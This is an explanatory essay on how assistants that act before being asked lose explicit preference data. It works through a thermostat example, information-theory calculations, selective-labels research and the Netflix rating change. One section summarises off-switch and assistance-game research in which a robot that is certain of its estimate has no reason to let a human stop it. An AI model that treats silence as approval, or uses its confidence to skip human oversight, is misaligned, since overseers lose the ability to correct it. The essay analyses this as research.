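# Assistants That Act Before They Are Asked, and the Loss of Explicit Preference Data

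## Preference learning and assistants that act first

Preference learning means estimating what a person wants from evidence such as requests, ratings, choices and behaviour. Streaming services, search engines, thermostats and chatbots all depend on it. Many of these systems used to wait for a request, but a growing number now act on a predicted need before anyone asks. This saves people effort but may also reduce the evidence the systems learn from.

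Suppose Anna's bedroom is too warm, and at ten in the evening she tells her home assistant to turn the heating down to 17 degrees. The assistant does so and records the temperature, the time and the fact that Anna cared enough to speak. If 17 degrees turns out to be too cold, she will probably say that too, since she is already giving instructions.

If Anna instead has an assistant that predicts her routine, it lowers the heating to 17 at a quarter to ten without being asked. On most evenings that is what she wanted, and she is saved from having to ask. One evening she has a cold and would have asked for 20. She may turn the heating back up, but she may also fetch a blanket, blame the chill on her fever, or already be asleep. In the last three cases, the record shows that the heating was lowered and she didn't respond, just as it would on an evening when she wanted 17.

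Thermostats already on the market come close to this. The fourth-generation Nest learns from the adjustments people make during the day, according to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*. In its Automatic setting, it changes the heating schedule and notifies the household. In its Suggestions setting, it proposes the change, and the person accepts or rejects it. Older Nest models choose only temperatures that a person has set at least once, according to Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule*. The thermostats learn the schedule from manual adjustments, and a good schedule gives people less reason to make them.

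### Signals, corrections and silence

Anna's instruction is an explicit signal, something a person does to tell the system what they want. Requests, ratings, corrections and answers to questions are all explicit signals. An implicit signal is behaviour with another purpose from which a system infers a preference, such as clicking, spending time viewing something or leaving a setting alone. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) distinguishes the two by noting that people who give implicit feedback are doing their own task and may not know that a system is using it.

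Behavior usually treated as implicit feedback can be a deliberate message. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin and found people skipping videos quickly, or clicking on purpose, to steer what the platform would show them next. A log of viewing times may not distinguish these deliberate skips from idle ones. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) warns designers that even small changes to an interface can alter the amount and type of implicit feedback, and advises against relying on it alone. An assistant that acts first makes a large change, because it removes the occasion to ask.

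Explicit signals have their own problem, selection bias, which arises when the cases with a recorded response differ systematically from the cases without one. Li and colleagues note from earlier research that only a small percentage of users volunteer explicit signals, and that those users tend to be more expressive.

A reactive assistant responds only when the user starts an exchange. A preemptive assistant, which researchers usually call "proactive", predicts a need and acts or offers something before the person asks. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email in which John proposes a meeting. The reactive agent waits for the user to request a calendar entry, while the proactive one picks up the email and offers to schedule the meeting. That agent still gets an explicit yes or no because it asks, whereas Anna's second assistant gets a response only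 if she objects. The assistants that companies launched in 2025 and 2026 include both kinds of behaviour, and some, like the since-retired briefing described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, did their research overnight without a new request.

If Anna turns the heating back up, she is making a correction, which means undoing, editing or rejecting something the assistant did. The correction rate, written c, is the share of the assistant's wrong actions that the person corrects. If the assistant sets the heating wrongly on ten evenings and Anna corrects it on three of them, c is 0.3. The other seven evenings end in silence, meaning no response to the assistant's action. Silence can mean satisfaction, indifference, resignation or not having noticed, and how much a system can learn from it depends heavily on c.

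### How human feedback trains a chatbot

Chatbots learn preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model towards answers that people prefer, based on recorded judgements or predictions of them. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the usual process. A language model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how much people would like a given output. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as currently one part of post-training, the work done on a language model after its initial training on text.

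Developers use a reward model mostly because a training run needs far more human judgements than anyone wants to pay for. The reward model predicts those judgements instead. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) states that some human feedback remains necessary if the reward is to reflect human preferences, and that developers can refine the reward model with further feedback as the language model improves.

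The early method trained several reward models in parallel and asked people to judge the comparisons on which the models' predictions differed most. This directed human attention to the least certain predictions. A preemptive assistant, such as the one controlling Anna's heating, also saves attention by acting without asking when its confidence is high, but this means it doesn't ask when it is confident and wrong.

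### One person's profile and everybody's model

When a request disappears, data can be lost to both the assistant's profile of one person, which might include Anna's bedtime temperature, and the provider's shared model, which is trained on many people and serves all of them. A missing request from Anna directly harms her profile but barely affects a model with millions of users. The shared model gets worse only if many people stop asking for the same sort of thing, or if those who still ask are unusual.

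A product can send data to either learner without sending it to the other. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes separate settings for memory, which personalises replies, and for whether conversations may train OpenAI's models. A user who keeps memory on and turns training off improves their own profile but generally contributes nothing to the shared model. Explicit feedback is one exception. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs up or thumbs down may send the entire conversation to training even after the user has opted out.

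Google draws a similar line for Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its Gemini assistant consult a user's email and photos. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* states that Gemini uses the inbox and photo library to write replies but does not train on them directly. Google does train on material such as the user's prompts and the model's responses. An assistant that worked from the inbox unprompted would still produce responses, but there would be no user prompts to go with them. This is an inference from the policy, and nobody has published a count of the missing prompts.

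The provider can also pay people to label data for the shared model, and no household can cut off that source. Lu and colleagues built a set of 1,760 recorded situations with tasks that an assistant might propose, and three annotators marked each proposal as one to accept or reject. A reward model trained on most of those labels matched the human majority on about 92% of the rest. No user had to request anything. But an annotator judges what a person in that situation would plausibly want, and can't know that Anna has a cold. Individual profiles can therefore become outdated even while paid labels keep the shared model supplied with data.

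### What nobody needs to dispute

People often like assistants that act first. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared a programming assistant that volunteered suggestions with a chat assistant that waited for questions, in a study of 65 students. The students passed roughly 12% to 18% more test cases with the volunteering versions. Of those who tried the two calmer versions, 90% and 80% preferred them to the ordinary chat, but only 47% preferred a pushier version that offered more suggestions after shorter pauses.

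Users often want to confirm an action beforehand, but they vary in how much initiative they welcome, according to earlier studies cited in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026). Designers have long disagreed about this too. *Having Lunch Now* (2025) describes the computer scientist Pattie Maes's view that growing complexity would make delegation to software unavoidable.

Not every lost request matters. If the system could predict with certainty that Anna will ask for 17 degrees tonight, hearing her ask would teach it nothing. Information is lost on the evenings when the prediction might be wrong, and predictions of this kind have often been wrong. In tests by Lu and colleagues with models from 2024, their reward model classified about half of the tasks proposed by their best system as unwanted.

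### The hypothesis in four claims

The hypothesis is that preemptive assistants weaken the evidence that would correct their own predictions. It rests on four claims:

1. The assistant's action replaces the request that the person would have made.
2. People rarely comment on what an assistant has done for them.
3. The system counts their silence as approval.
4. The system trains its later predictions on that supposed approval.

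Each can be false while the others hold. For example, a household might stop asking for heating changes but still correct every mistake, so the profile would stay accurate.

The replacement claim is the easiest to test. The cleanest method is a hold-out, in which the assistant does not act on a randomly chosen set of occasions, so that researchers can observe people's own requests. The claim gains support if people ask for a task much less often where the assistant already does it. It fails if they keep asking at the same rate, and it matters much less if they use the time saved to make other, more detailed requests.

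The closest experiment involves an assistant that asks questions. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people judged an assistant's recommendations for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Those participants then wrote follow-up requests on 40% of occasions, compared with 54% in the other group, and made fewer requests based on personal taste (11% compared with 19%). The assistant's initiative did reduce theirs, but it also collected two answers about their preferences, which an assistant that acts without asking would not. Chen and colleagues' study hints at the opposite effect, since students kept pressing a button for extra suggestions while the assistant was already volunteering them.

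In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), 18 computer science students worked with a programming assistant that stepped in unprompted 398 times. The students engaged with 53.3% of these interventions, found 12.1% disruptive and dismissed or reversed them, and ignored or never noticed the remaining 34.7%. Chen and colleagues provided buttons for accepting and deleting suggestions and logged 75 uses across their whole study, 69 to accept and only 6 to reject. Some participants called the buttons unnecessary. The accept button also moved a suggestion into the chat for follow-up questions, so clicking it didn't necessarily mean approval.

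Low counts alone do not prove much, since people may have had little to complain about. Researchers need to measure c, which requires knowing independently which actions were wrong. Zheng and colleagues knew this because they had planted the errors, making each faulty answer break one requirement that the participant could see. Participants named the error in 38% of faulty answers when the assistant had asked no questions and in 30% when it had, a difference that could be due to chance. Their task was to evaluate the answers, so Anna, who is half asleep, may well do worse, although feeling the cold gives her an advantage.

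Documentation or code that records an uncorrected action as a success would show that a system counts silence as approval. A system that discards silent occasions, or discounts them by an estimate of c, would be a counterexample to the claim about silence. Whether silence should count as approval is a separate question. Zheng and colleagues asked participants afterwards what they had noticed. Those who reported noticing nothing had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 92% of the time, and those with a vague suspicion 90%. Even people who said they had spotted the specific error left it unchanged in 24% of cases. These are recollections, but they make it hard to assume that people approve of an answer because they leave it unchanged.

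Some evidence supports the more relaxed view. *Bsmooth* (2016), a study of software that clears up ambiguous search terms, identifies the central problem with implicit feedback as the difficulty of distinguishing satisfaction with a default from indifference or "laziness". But its experiments found fairly similar rates of choice under explicit and implicit feedback, so accepting the default was a decent guide to what people wanted in that narrow task. The researchers could establish this only because they had explicit answers for comparison.

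*Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that builds a personal profile from running counts of when a user welcomes an interruption and when that user prefers quiet. The counts are sorted by time of day and activity, and the assistant updates them without retraining any model. As entries accumulate, its estimates become better informed and more certain. The design assumes that feedback arrives after every decision. The benchmark behind the paper's tests builds on simulated users, who reliably supply that feedback, but real users can't be relied on to do so. If a product recorded each unanswered interruption as a welcome one, the counts would drift towards interrupting, and the system would become more certain as its error grew.

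The training claim would gain support if the gap between what the assistant predicts and what people request during hold-outs widened over months. The claim would fail if providers left silent occasions out of training, or if paid labels and occasional questions kept the predictions accurate. Short experiments cannot settle this. Zheng and colleagues' participants typically finished in 17 minutes, and the programming studies lasted an afternoon at most. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026) calls for longitudinal studies because the effects of proactive agents may become visible only over time.

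## What a request reveals that silence does not

Until researchers run those longer studies, a simple calculation can illustrate how much evidence could be lost. Suppose Anna's heating needs setting 100 times a month, and each time she wants one of eight temperatures. Her home assistant's best guess is right with probability q = 0.9. When the guess is wrong, the other seven temperatures are equally likely. Anna's correction rate, c, is 0.3 as before. These numbers are illustrative, and a real household's could be very different.

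If the assistant waits, Anna makes 100 requests and it learns what she wants each time. If it acts first, it is right 90 times, and Anna corrects 3 of its 10 mistakes. She says nothing the other 97 times, including 7 when the temperature is wrong. A system that counts silence as approval would calculate its accuracy as 97% instead of 90%.

The apparent accuracy is 1 − (1 − q)c, which rises as c falls. If Anna gets tired of correcting the heating and c drops to 0.05, the apparent accuracy rises to 99.5%, although the assistant has not improved.

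### How much to believe a silence

Silence is still weak evidence that the setting was right. Anna is silent after every right setting, which has probability q, and after the wrong settings she lets pass, which have probability (1 − q)(1 − c). The chance that a silent occasion was a right one is the first of these divided by their sum:

P(right | silence) = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − c)) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.07) ≈ 0.93

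A silent evening should therefore move the assistant's confidence from 90% to about 93%. Reading silence as approval moves it to 100%.

A provider that knew c could divide the 3 corrections by 0.3 to get the true 10 errors. But the log contains only the corrections, which occur at a rate of (1 − q)c = 0.03. The log would look the same if the assistant were right 97% of the time and the user corrected every mistake, or if it were wrong 60% of the time and the user corrected 5% of mistakes. More data of the same kind doesn't separate these cases. After a year, or 1,200 occasions, the system would estimate its accuracy at 97%, give or take one percentage point, and the true 90% would lie far outside that margin.

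### Requests and corrections in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Before Anna speaks, the uncertainty about which temperature she wants is:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ (0.1/7) ≈ 0.75 bits

A request removes all of the uncertainty about Anna's preference. If the assistant acts first, her response removes only about 0.19 bits on average, roughly a quarter as much.

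Most of the difference comes from unexpected requests. A request for the expected temperature carries only 0.15 bits because it was already likely, while a request for an unexpected one carries about 6.1 bits. In a month when the assistant waits to be asked, the 90 expected requests provide about 14 bits and the 10 unexpected ones about 61, for a total of 75. In a month when it acts first, the 3 corrections provide about 18 bits and the 97 silences less than one bit in total. About 43 of the 56 bits lost come from the seven mistakes that Anna did not correct.

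The correction rate therefore matters a great deal. With q fixed at 0.9, the model gives:

| Correction rate c | Corrections per 100 occasions | Uncorrected errors | Apparent accuracy | P(right given silence) | Bits per occasion | Average occasions until a lasting change surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 100% | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 92% | 98% | 0.55 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 97% | 93% | 0.19 | 3.3 |
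| 0.05 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 99.5% | 90% | 0.03 | 20 |

The last column covers a preference that changes permanently. Suppose Anna buys a thicker duvet and from then on wants 15 degrees at night. An assistant that waits to be asked gets the new temperature with her next request. An assistant that keeps setting 17 is wrong every time, and she corrects each mistake with probability c, so her first correction takes 1/c occasions on average. At c = 0.05 the average is 20 occasions, and there is about a one-in-five chance that she leaves the first thirty mistakes uncorrected. Twenty occasions take less than a week for a task that comes up 100 times a month, but well over a year for one that comes up monthly, such as reordering a household supply.

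One correction also doesn't show that the change will last, since Anna may just have felt hot that night. If the assistant needs three corrections before it revises her profile, the revision takes an average of 10 occasions at c = 0.3 and 60 at c = 0.05.

### Changing the assumptions

The model assumes Anna makes a request on every occasion, which favors waiting. People often put up with a slightly wrong temperature instead, and a household that rarely makes requests has few to lose when the assistant acts first. If Anna asked on only a quarter of occasions, chosen at random, her requests would provide about 0.19 bits per occasion, no more than acting first provides at c = 0.3.

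In the model, Anna corrects the assistant by naming the temperature she wants, an assumption that favors acting first. If she only presses "undo", the assistant learns that 17 was wrong but not which temperature would have been right, and the average falls from 0.19 bits to 0.11.

Treating c as a single number also hides differences between people and between errors. An average of 0.3 could mean that half of people correct 60% of errors and the other half correct none, so changes in the second half's preferences never surface. But people are probably more likely to correct a freezing bedroom than one that is a degree too cool. If so, the uncorrected errors are mostly small, and the loss of data matters less than the count suggests.

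The more accurately the assistant predicts, the less information it loses by acting first. At q = 0.99, a request provides only 0.11 bits and the response to acting first provides 0.03. The proportion lost is still about three-quarters, but the assistant has little left to learn until Anna's preferences change and q drops without its knowledge.

Requests can also be mistaken. Anna might say 17 when she means 19, or ask for a temperature that turns out to be uncomfortable. If 10% of her requests are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other seven temperatures, a request provides 0.48 bits of information instead of 0.75. A request that contradicts the prediction is then right only 48% of the time, as is the prediction, so an assistant with a good record has some reason to doubt a surprising request. A correction may be better evidence, because Anna makes it after feeling the result.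 This is an advantage of acting first, but only if she makes the correction.

### Tasting apples

Learning theorists have studied a simplified version of this problem for decades. A learner sees a series of apples and must taste or discard each one. Only tasting reveals whether an apple is good. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes. Long, Helmbold and Littlestone analysed this kind of one-sided feedback in *Apple tasting* (2000). Raman, Subedi and colleagues point out in *Apple Tasting* (2023) that spam filters are a practical case, because people often don't check the messages that a filter has marked as spam.

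For Anna's assistant, waiting corresponds to tasting an apple. It takes Anna some effort and reveals what she wanted. Acting first corresponds to discarding the apple, except that when c is above zero, Anna occasionally complains about what the assistant did.

One-sided feedback can lead to many more mistakes. Suppose a learner that is always told whether an apple was good would taste at most M₊ rotten apples and discard at most M₋ good ones. Long and colleagues showed how to convert it into a learner that finds out only when it tastes the apple, and that makes at most M₊ + 2√(T·M₋) mistakes on average over T apples. If M₊ and M₋ are both 5, the limit over a year of 1,200 occasions rises from 10 mistakes to about 160, though an actual learner could make far fewer.

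Raman and colleagues worked out how fast a learner's mistakes must grow with the number of apples, T, when some fixed rule correctly labels every apple. The number of mistakes either stays bounded, grows with the square root of T, or grows in proportion to T. The square-root case doesn't occur with full feedback, and two of their examples show where it comes from. If only one kind of apple is bad, the learner can taste everything and make a single mistake. But a learner that discards everything when only one kind is good never finds out which kind that is, so it has to keep tasting apples, and each bad one it tastes is a mistake.

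An assistant that is usually right still needs to find the rare occasions when its prediction fails, and its normal behaviour provides little evidence about them. The remedy in apple-tasting theory is to keep tasting at a declining rate, which here means sometimes waiting for the user to ask. Nearly all the early methods chose when to taste at random, but *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives a broadly applicable method without randomness, so an assistant could in principle follow a planned schedule of waiting.

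Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the learner choose which apple to consider next. This adds a fourth possibility, in which the number of mistakes keeps growing but no faster than the logarithm of the number of apples. Their practical example is a company deciding which job applicants to interview. An assistant sorting a backlog of email could choose its cases in the same way, but a heating controller has to handle evenings in the order they occur.

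These results are for the worst case, in which an opponent chooses the apples or their labels, but Anna is not trying to fool her thermostat. They also compare the learner with the best fixed rule, which is too easy a standard if her preferences change. Acting can also teach an assistant more than waiting does. If Anna doesn't know that her assistant could find cheaper electricity, waiting for a request teaches it nothing, and it can learn whether she wants this only by offering.

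### Selective labels

Statisticians face the same difficulty when earlier decisions determine which outcomes they can see. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. Because judges choose whom to release, the released defendants are not a random sample, and a model's accuracy on them may be a poor guide to its accuracy on everyone else. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that detention hides whether the person would have committed another crime, one of the outcomes that courts' risk-assessment tools are supposed to predict.

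D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core of the problem as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the old one. In Anna's house, the old system is the assistant itself. Its actions are easier to explain than a judge's bail decisions, because a provider can log exactly why its software acted, while a judge may rely on things that no file records. But Anna's decisions about whether to correct the heating are just as hard to explain as a judge's, because the log doesn't record her reasons (she was asleep, or she blamed her cold).

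Ordinary corrections for selection bias give extra weight to the recorded cases that resemble the missing ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that such methods often fail on selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced the decision. For example, if Anna's assistant acts whenever its confidence exceeds 80%, the data contain no requests from high-confidence evenings, so there are no similar cases to weight more heavily.

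*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single answer only under two conditions. First, among cases with the same recorded features, whether the outcome is missing must not depend on the outcome. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of being observed. Anna's log fails the first condition because she speaks up only when the setting is wrong, and an assistant with a fixed confidence threshold fails the second. Without such conditions, a statistician can usually give only a range. If a log shows 3 corrections in 100 occasions and nothing else is known, the true error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 100%.

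Differences between decision-makers can narrow the gap. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a lenient judge releases some people whom a stricter one would detain. If cases reach judges more or less at random, the lenient judge's records include some of the outcomes missing from the stricter judge's. A provider could try the same with households that use different settings, such as Automatic and Suggestions on the newest Nest. But people choose those settings themselves, and those who want to approve every change may well have different tastes from those who don't.

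### Horvitz's threshold for acting

An assistant that acts before it is asked loses evidence of what the user wants. Whether it should still act first depends on what it gains. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out a rule for this decision, using LookOut, a Microsoft system that read the user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

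The rule compares the expected value of acting with that of not acting. Let b be the benefit of acting when the person wants the action, and d the harm of acting when the person doesn't, both measured against doing nothing. If p is the probability that the action is wanted, acting is worth pb − (1 − p)d. This is positive when p is above the threshold:

p* = d / (b + d)

Suppose a correct heating change saves Anna one unit of effort and a wrong one adds four. Then p* is 0.8, so an assistant that is 90% sure should act, for an expected gain of 0.5 units.

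Horvitz also allowed for asking first, which is usually worse than a correct action and better than a wrong one. If a question reduces Anna's benefit by 0.3 units, and she always answers correctly, the assistant should do nothing when p is below 0.3, ask when it is between 0.3 and about 0.93, and act without asking when it is higher. At 90% confidence, asking is worth 0.6 units, slightly more than acting.

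The harm d depends on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. LookOut let users set the values or choose the two thresholds directly.

Horvitz's equations have no term for what the system would learn by waiting. LookOut kept learning by storing a message as relevant to scheduling if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it. The more often LookOut opened the calendar itself, the fewer examples it would collect of users opening it on their own. This is an inference from the design, since Horvitz reports no measurement of it.

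### Adding the value of a request

The missing term is the value of information, V, which is how much better future decisions become because of what the assistant learns now. Acting is worthwhile only when pb − (1 − p)d is greater than V, which raises the threshold for p to (d + V) / (b + d).

The worked model gives a rough value for V. Suppose half of the assistant's 10% chance of error is a chance, s = 0.05, that Anna's preference has changed for good. If it has, each further wrong setting costs her five units compared with the right one. If the assistant acts now, it will make (1 − c)/c more wrong settings on average before the change surfaces. If it waits now, her request reveals the change immediately. So:

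V = s(b + d)(1 − c)/c

At c = 0.3, V is about 0.58 and the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.92, so an assistant that is 90% sure should wait this time. At c = 0.8, V is 0.06 and the same assistant should act. At c = 0.05, V is 4.75 and the threshold is above 1, so no level of confidence justifies acting until the assistant has heard from her.

Once Anna has made a request, s drops close to zero and V drops with it, so acting is again the better choice until her preferences have had time to change. By this calculation, the assistant should mostly act and occasionally wait, and it should wait more often in households that seldom correct it.

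The formula assumes that one request settles the matter, that the arrangement will continue for a long time, and that the assistant knows c. The last assumption is the most problematic, because the assistant can't learn c from Anna's log. If it wrongly assumed that she corrected everything, it would set V to zero and never wait.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reach a similar conclusion in AI safety research. In *The Off-Switch Game*, they consider a robot that can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and let a human decide whether to stop it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain how valuable the action is.

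If the human stops exactly the harmful actions, announcing is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the action might be either good or harmful. In the example of Anna's heating, acting immediately is worth 0.5, while announcing is worth 0.9 because she allows the 90% of changes she wants and blocks the rest. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to a theorem from decision theory that free information never has negative expected value to a rational decision-maker.

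The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the advantage of announcing over the next best option:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is how sharply the probability that the human allows the action rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. Announcing is worthwhile when the robot is unsure and the human's choices reflect what is good for them. As σ shrinks towards zero, the first term disappears, so a robot that is certain of its estimate has no reason to consult someone who sometimes errs.

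*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) obtains a similar result. When the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. Treating silence as approval removes that uncertainty without good reason. After a month of "97% approval", Anna's assistant would have much less cause to consult her, even though its true accuracy had not changed.

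The game also assumes that an announcement takes no effort to read and that the human is paying attention. In the game, not pressing the switch is a decision to let the action proceed, but if Anna doesn't respond to a phone notification at a quarter to ten, her phone may be in another room. If she blocks only 30% of the unwanted changes, announcing is worth 0.62, still more than acting immediately. If the effort of reading the announcement also lowers the value by 0.3 units, announcing is worth 0.32, less than acting immediately. The game is played only once, so it leaves out the benefit of her answer on later evenings.

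### Assistance games

The off-switch game follows the template of a broader theory. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot both score points according to the human's preferences, which only the human knows. Researchers now usually call these assistance games. In the older method, inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes someone's behaviour and infers which preferences would explain it, assuming that the person is only doing the task. In an assistance game, the person also has a reason to teach the robot what they prefer.

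In one example, a human makes two items, in any combination of paperclips and staples. A robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the human slightly prefers staples, valuing each at 0.51 and each paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that took this choice at face value would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, giving up 0.02 in value, the robot can infer near-indifference and make 50 of each, worth 50.

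People who know that a system is learning from them have reason to behave differently, and the change can help both sides. Users of Douyin and Xiaohongshu who deliberately skip videos seem to be doing something like this. An assistant that acts first gives people fewer chances to do so. The paper's two-phase version shows the extreme case. The human and the robot first take turns, and then the robot works alone, with no further evidence about what the human wants. The best it can do then is act on the average of its current beliefs.

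The theory assumes that the human knows their own preferences and that these stay fixed. Its best solution also requires the two players to coordinate perfectly in advance. Anna and her thermostat have not done this, and if she doesn't know what it infers from a correction, she can't choose corrections that teach it her preferences.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) credits Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that this kind of assistant can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning. Reward learning first estimates what the person wants and then acts on the estimate. In an assistance game, the same policy learns and acts, so it can plan around what it expects to learn. It might warm the house to a level that suits any of Anna's likely requests and leave the last two degrees until she speaks,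 but this helps only if she still has a reason to speak.

### When people are still finding out what they like

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that people know their own preferences. A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options, or "arms", with unknown average payoffs. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm, the robot decides which one to pull, and only the human observes the payoff.

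A robot can do lasting harm by assuming that the human already knows which option is best. Chan and colleagues prove that if the robot always chooses the option the human has suggested most often, the pair can get stuck with a bad option forever, because the human never gets to try the better one. Similarly, an assistant that set the heating to 17 every night because of Anna's early requests could keep her from finding out that she sleeps better at 19.

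They also prove that if all N arms are equally likely to be the best and the robot picks a wrong one with probability at most f, the human's choices must have carried at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits about which arm is best. For eight options and a 10% error rate, that is 1.7 bits. The worked model needs slightly more, 2.25 bits, because complete ignorance about eight temperatures is 3 bits of uncertainty and an assistant with q = 0.9 still has 0.75 bits. The robot in the bandit can learn only from the human's choices. A real product can also use other customers' data or a sensor reading, which makes it less dependent on Anna but doesn't tell it how she differs from everyone else.

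In simulations with 50 rounds and four arms, how much a human's choices revealed predicted success with a robot's help better than how well the human played alone. Sticking with an arm after a win and switching after a loss performs poorly without help. But the robot can infer from each choice exactly what happened in the last round, and with its assistance this strategy did almost as well as the best unassisted one. Across the simulated strategies, those that revealed more in the first five rounds tended to have lower losses with assistance (correlation −0.82).

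Chan and colleagues also tested a preemptive version, which is the closest of these formal models to Anna's assistant. The robot moves first and either pulls an arm or lets the human choose, so it learns about the human's choices only when it gives up its turn. The researchers trained the robot by trial and error instead of programming a strategy, and it settled on three stages. It first pulled the arms itself so that the human could experience them and form preferences, then let the human choose and watched, and finally pulled the arm that seemed best based on those choices.

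The payoffs in these simulations never changed, so the robot could safely stop watching. If preferences drift, it would need to resume watching from time to time. The simulated humans also followed simple rules that the robot had trained with. When it trained on the wrong rule, its help often made things worse. No real person took part, and Chan later wrote in *summarizing and reviewing my earliest ml research paper* that a test with real human data would have made the paper much stronger.

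### From small games to real assistants

Assistance games have had little influence on the assistants that people use. In *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*, Chan argues that they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. RLHF, the standard approach by 2022, adopted a form of learning a reward from human preferences that he calls much cruder. It has no human acting alongside the AI, and it doesn't explicitly represent people's uncertainty about what they want.

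In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues tried to close the gap in scale. Earlier studies typically used small grid worlds with goals such as collecting lemons, and allowed ten or fewer possible settings for the human's preferences. Their environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. They criticise autocomplete-style coding assistants for predicting or replacing the user's actions instead of complementing them. They also say that scaling up requires an accurate model of user behaviour. For Anna's assistant, that model would have to include how often she lets a mistake pass, which its log does not record.

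Ananthakrishnan and colleagues gave the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for repeated assistance games in which preferences may change from round to round. The average score of the human and assistant approaches at least 63% of what the best joint strategy would have earned. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can guarantee a higher fraction.

The guarantee requires that in every round the human acts first, the assistant sees that action and responds, and then both see the resulting reward. A preemptive assistant reverses the first two steps, and a product that gets no feedback from Anna never sees the reward. The sequence of preferences must also be independent of what the assistant does. The paper proves that learning has fundamental limits when an adversary can choose each new preference in response to earlier rounds. Anna is not an adversary,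 but if her assistant has kept the bedroom at 17 degrees for two winters, that may be part of why she now likes it that way.

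## Netflix and YouTube: from ratings to viewing behaviour

Anna's thermostat is invented, but streaming services have faced a real version of its problem for almost two decades. The recommendations on a home page are predictions of what someone wants to watch, made before they search. Netflix and YouTube both began by asking viewers for star ratings but came to depend much more on what people watch.

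### Netflix replaces stars with thumbs

When Netflix mailed DVDs, it couldn't tell whether a customer had watched a disc. Star ratings were its main evidence that someone had seen a film, so Netflix treated recommendation as predicting how many stars, from one to five, each person would give each title.

Netflix held a public contest to improve its predictions of users' ratings, and in 2009 it paid $1 million to a team that had made them 10% more accurate. It never used the winning code. According to the newsletter Normcore Tech, the company thought the improvement didn't justify the engineering work, and its business was moving from DVDs to streaming. Netflix did use algorithms from the contest's first year, and a commenter at FlowingData (2012) wrote that they were still a key part of the recommender.

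Streaming let Netflix record what people played, when and on which device, and what they searched for. Its engineers found this data more useful than predicted ratings.

Netflix at one point held more than 10 billion star ratings, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Netflix is replacing its star ratings with thumbs up and thumbs downs*. Liedtke (2017) reported in *Netflix is looking for a thumbs-up as star ratings fade away* that the company switched to thumbs up and thumbs down in April 2017 because it still wanted more feedback than it was getting.

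The company also doubted what the stars meant. Todd Yellin, its vice-president of product, described a gap between how people rated titles and what they watched, according to Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017). People would give a serious documentary five stars and a silly film three, then watch silly films more often. A Netflix spokesperson told FactorDaily that members were sometimes unsure how a rating affected their recommendations. The company believed that most of them used stars to judge a title's quality, as a critic would, while Netflix wanted to know how much they had enjoyed it. (Whether frequent viewing is a better guide to what people want is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

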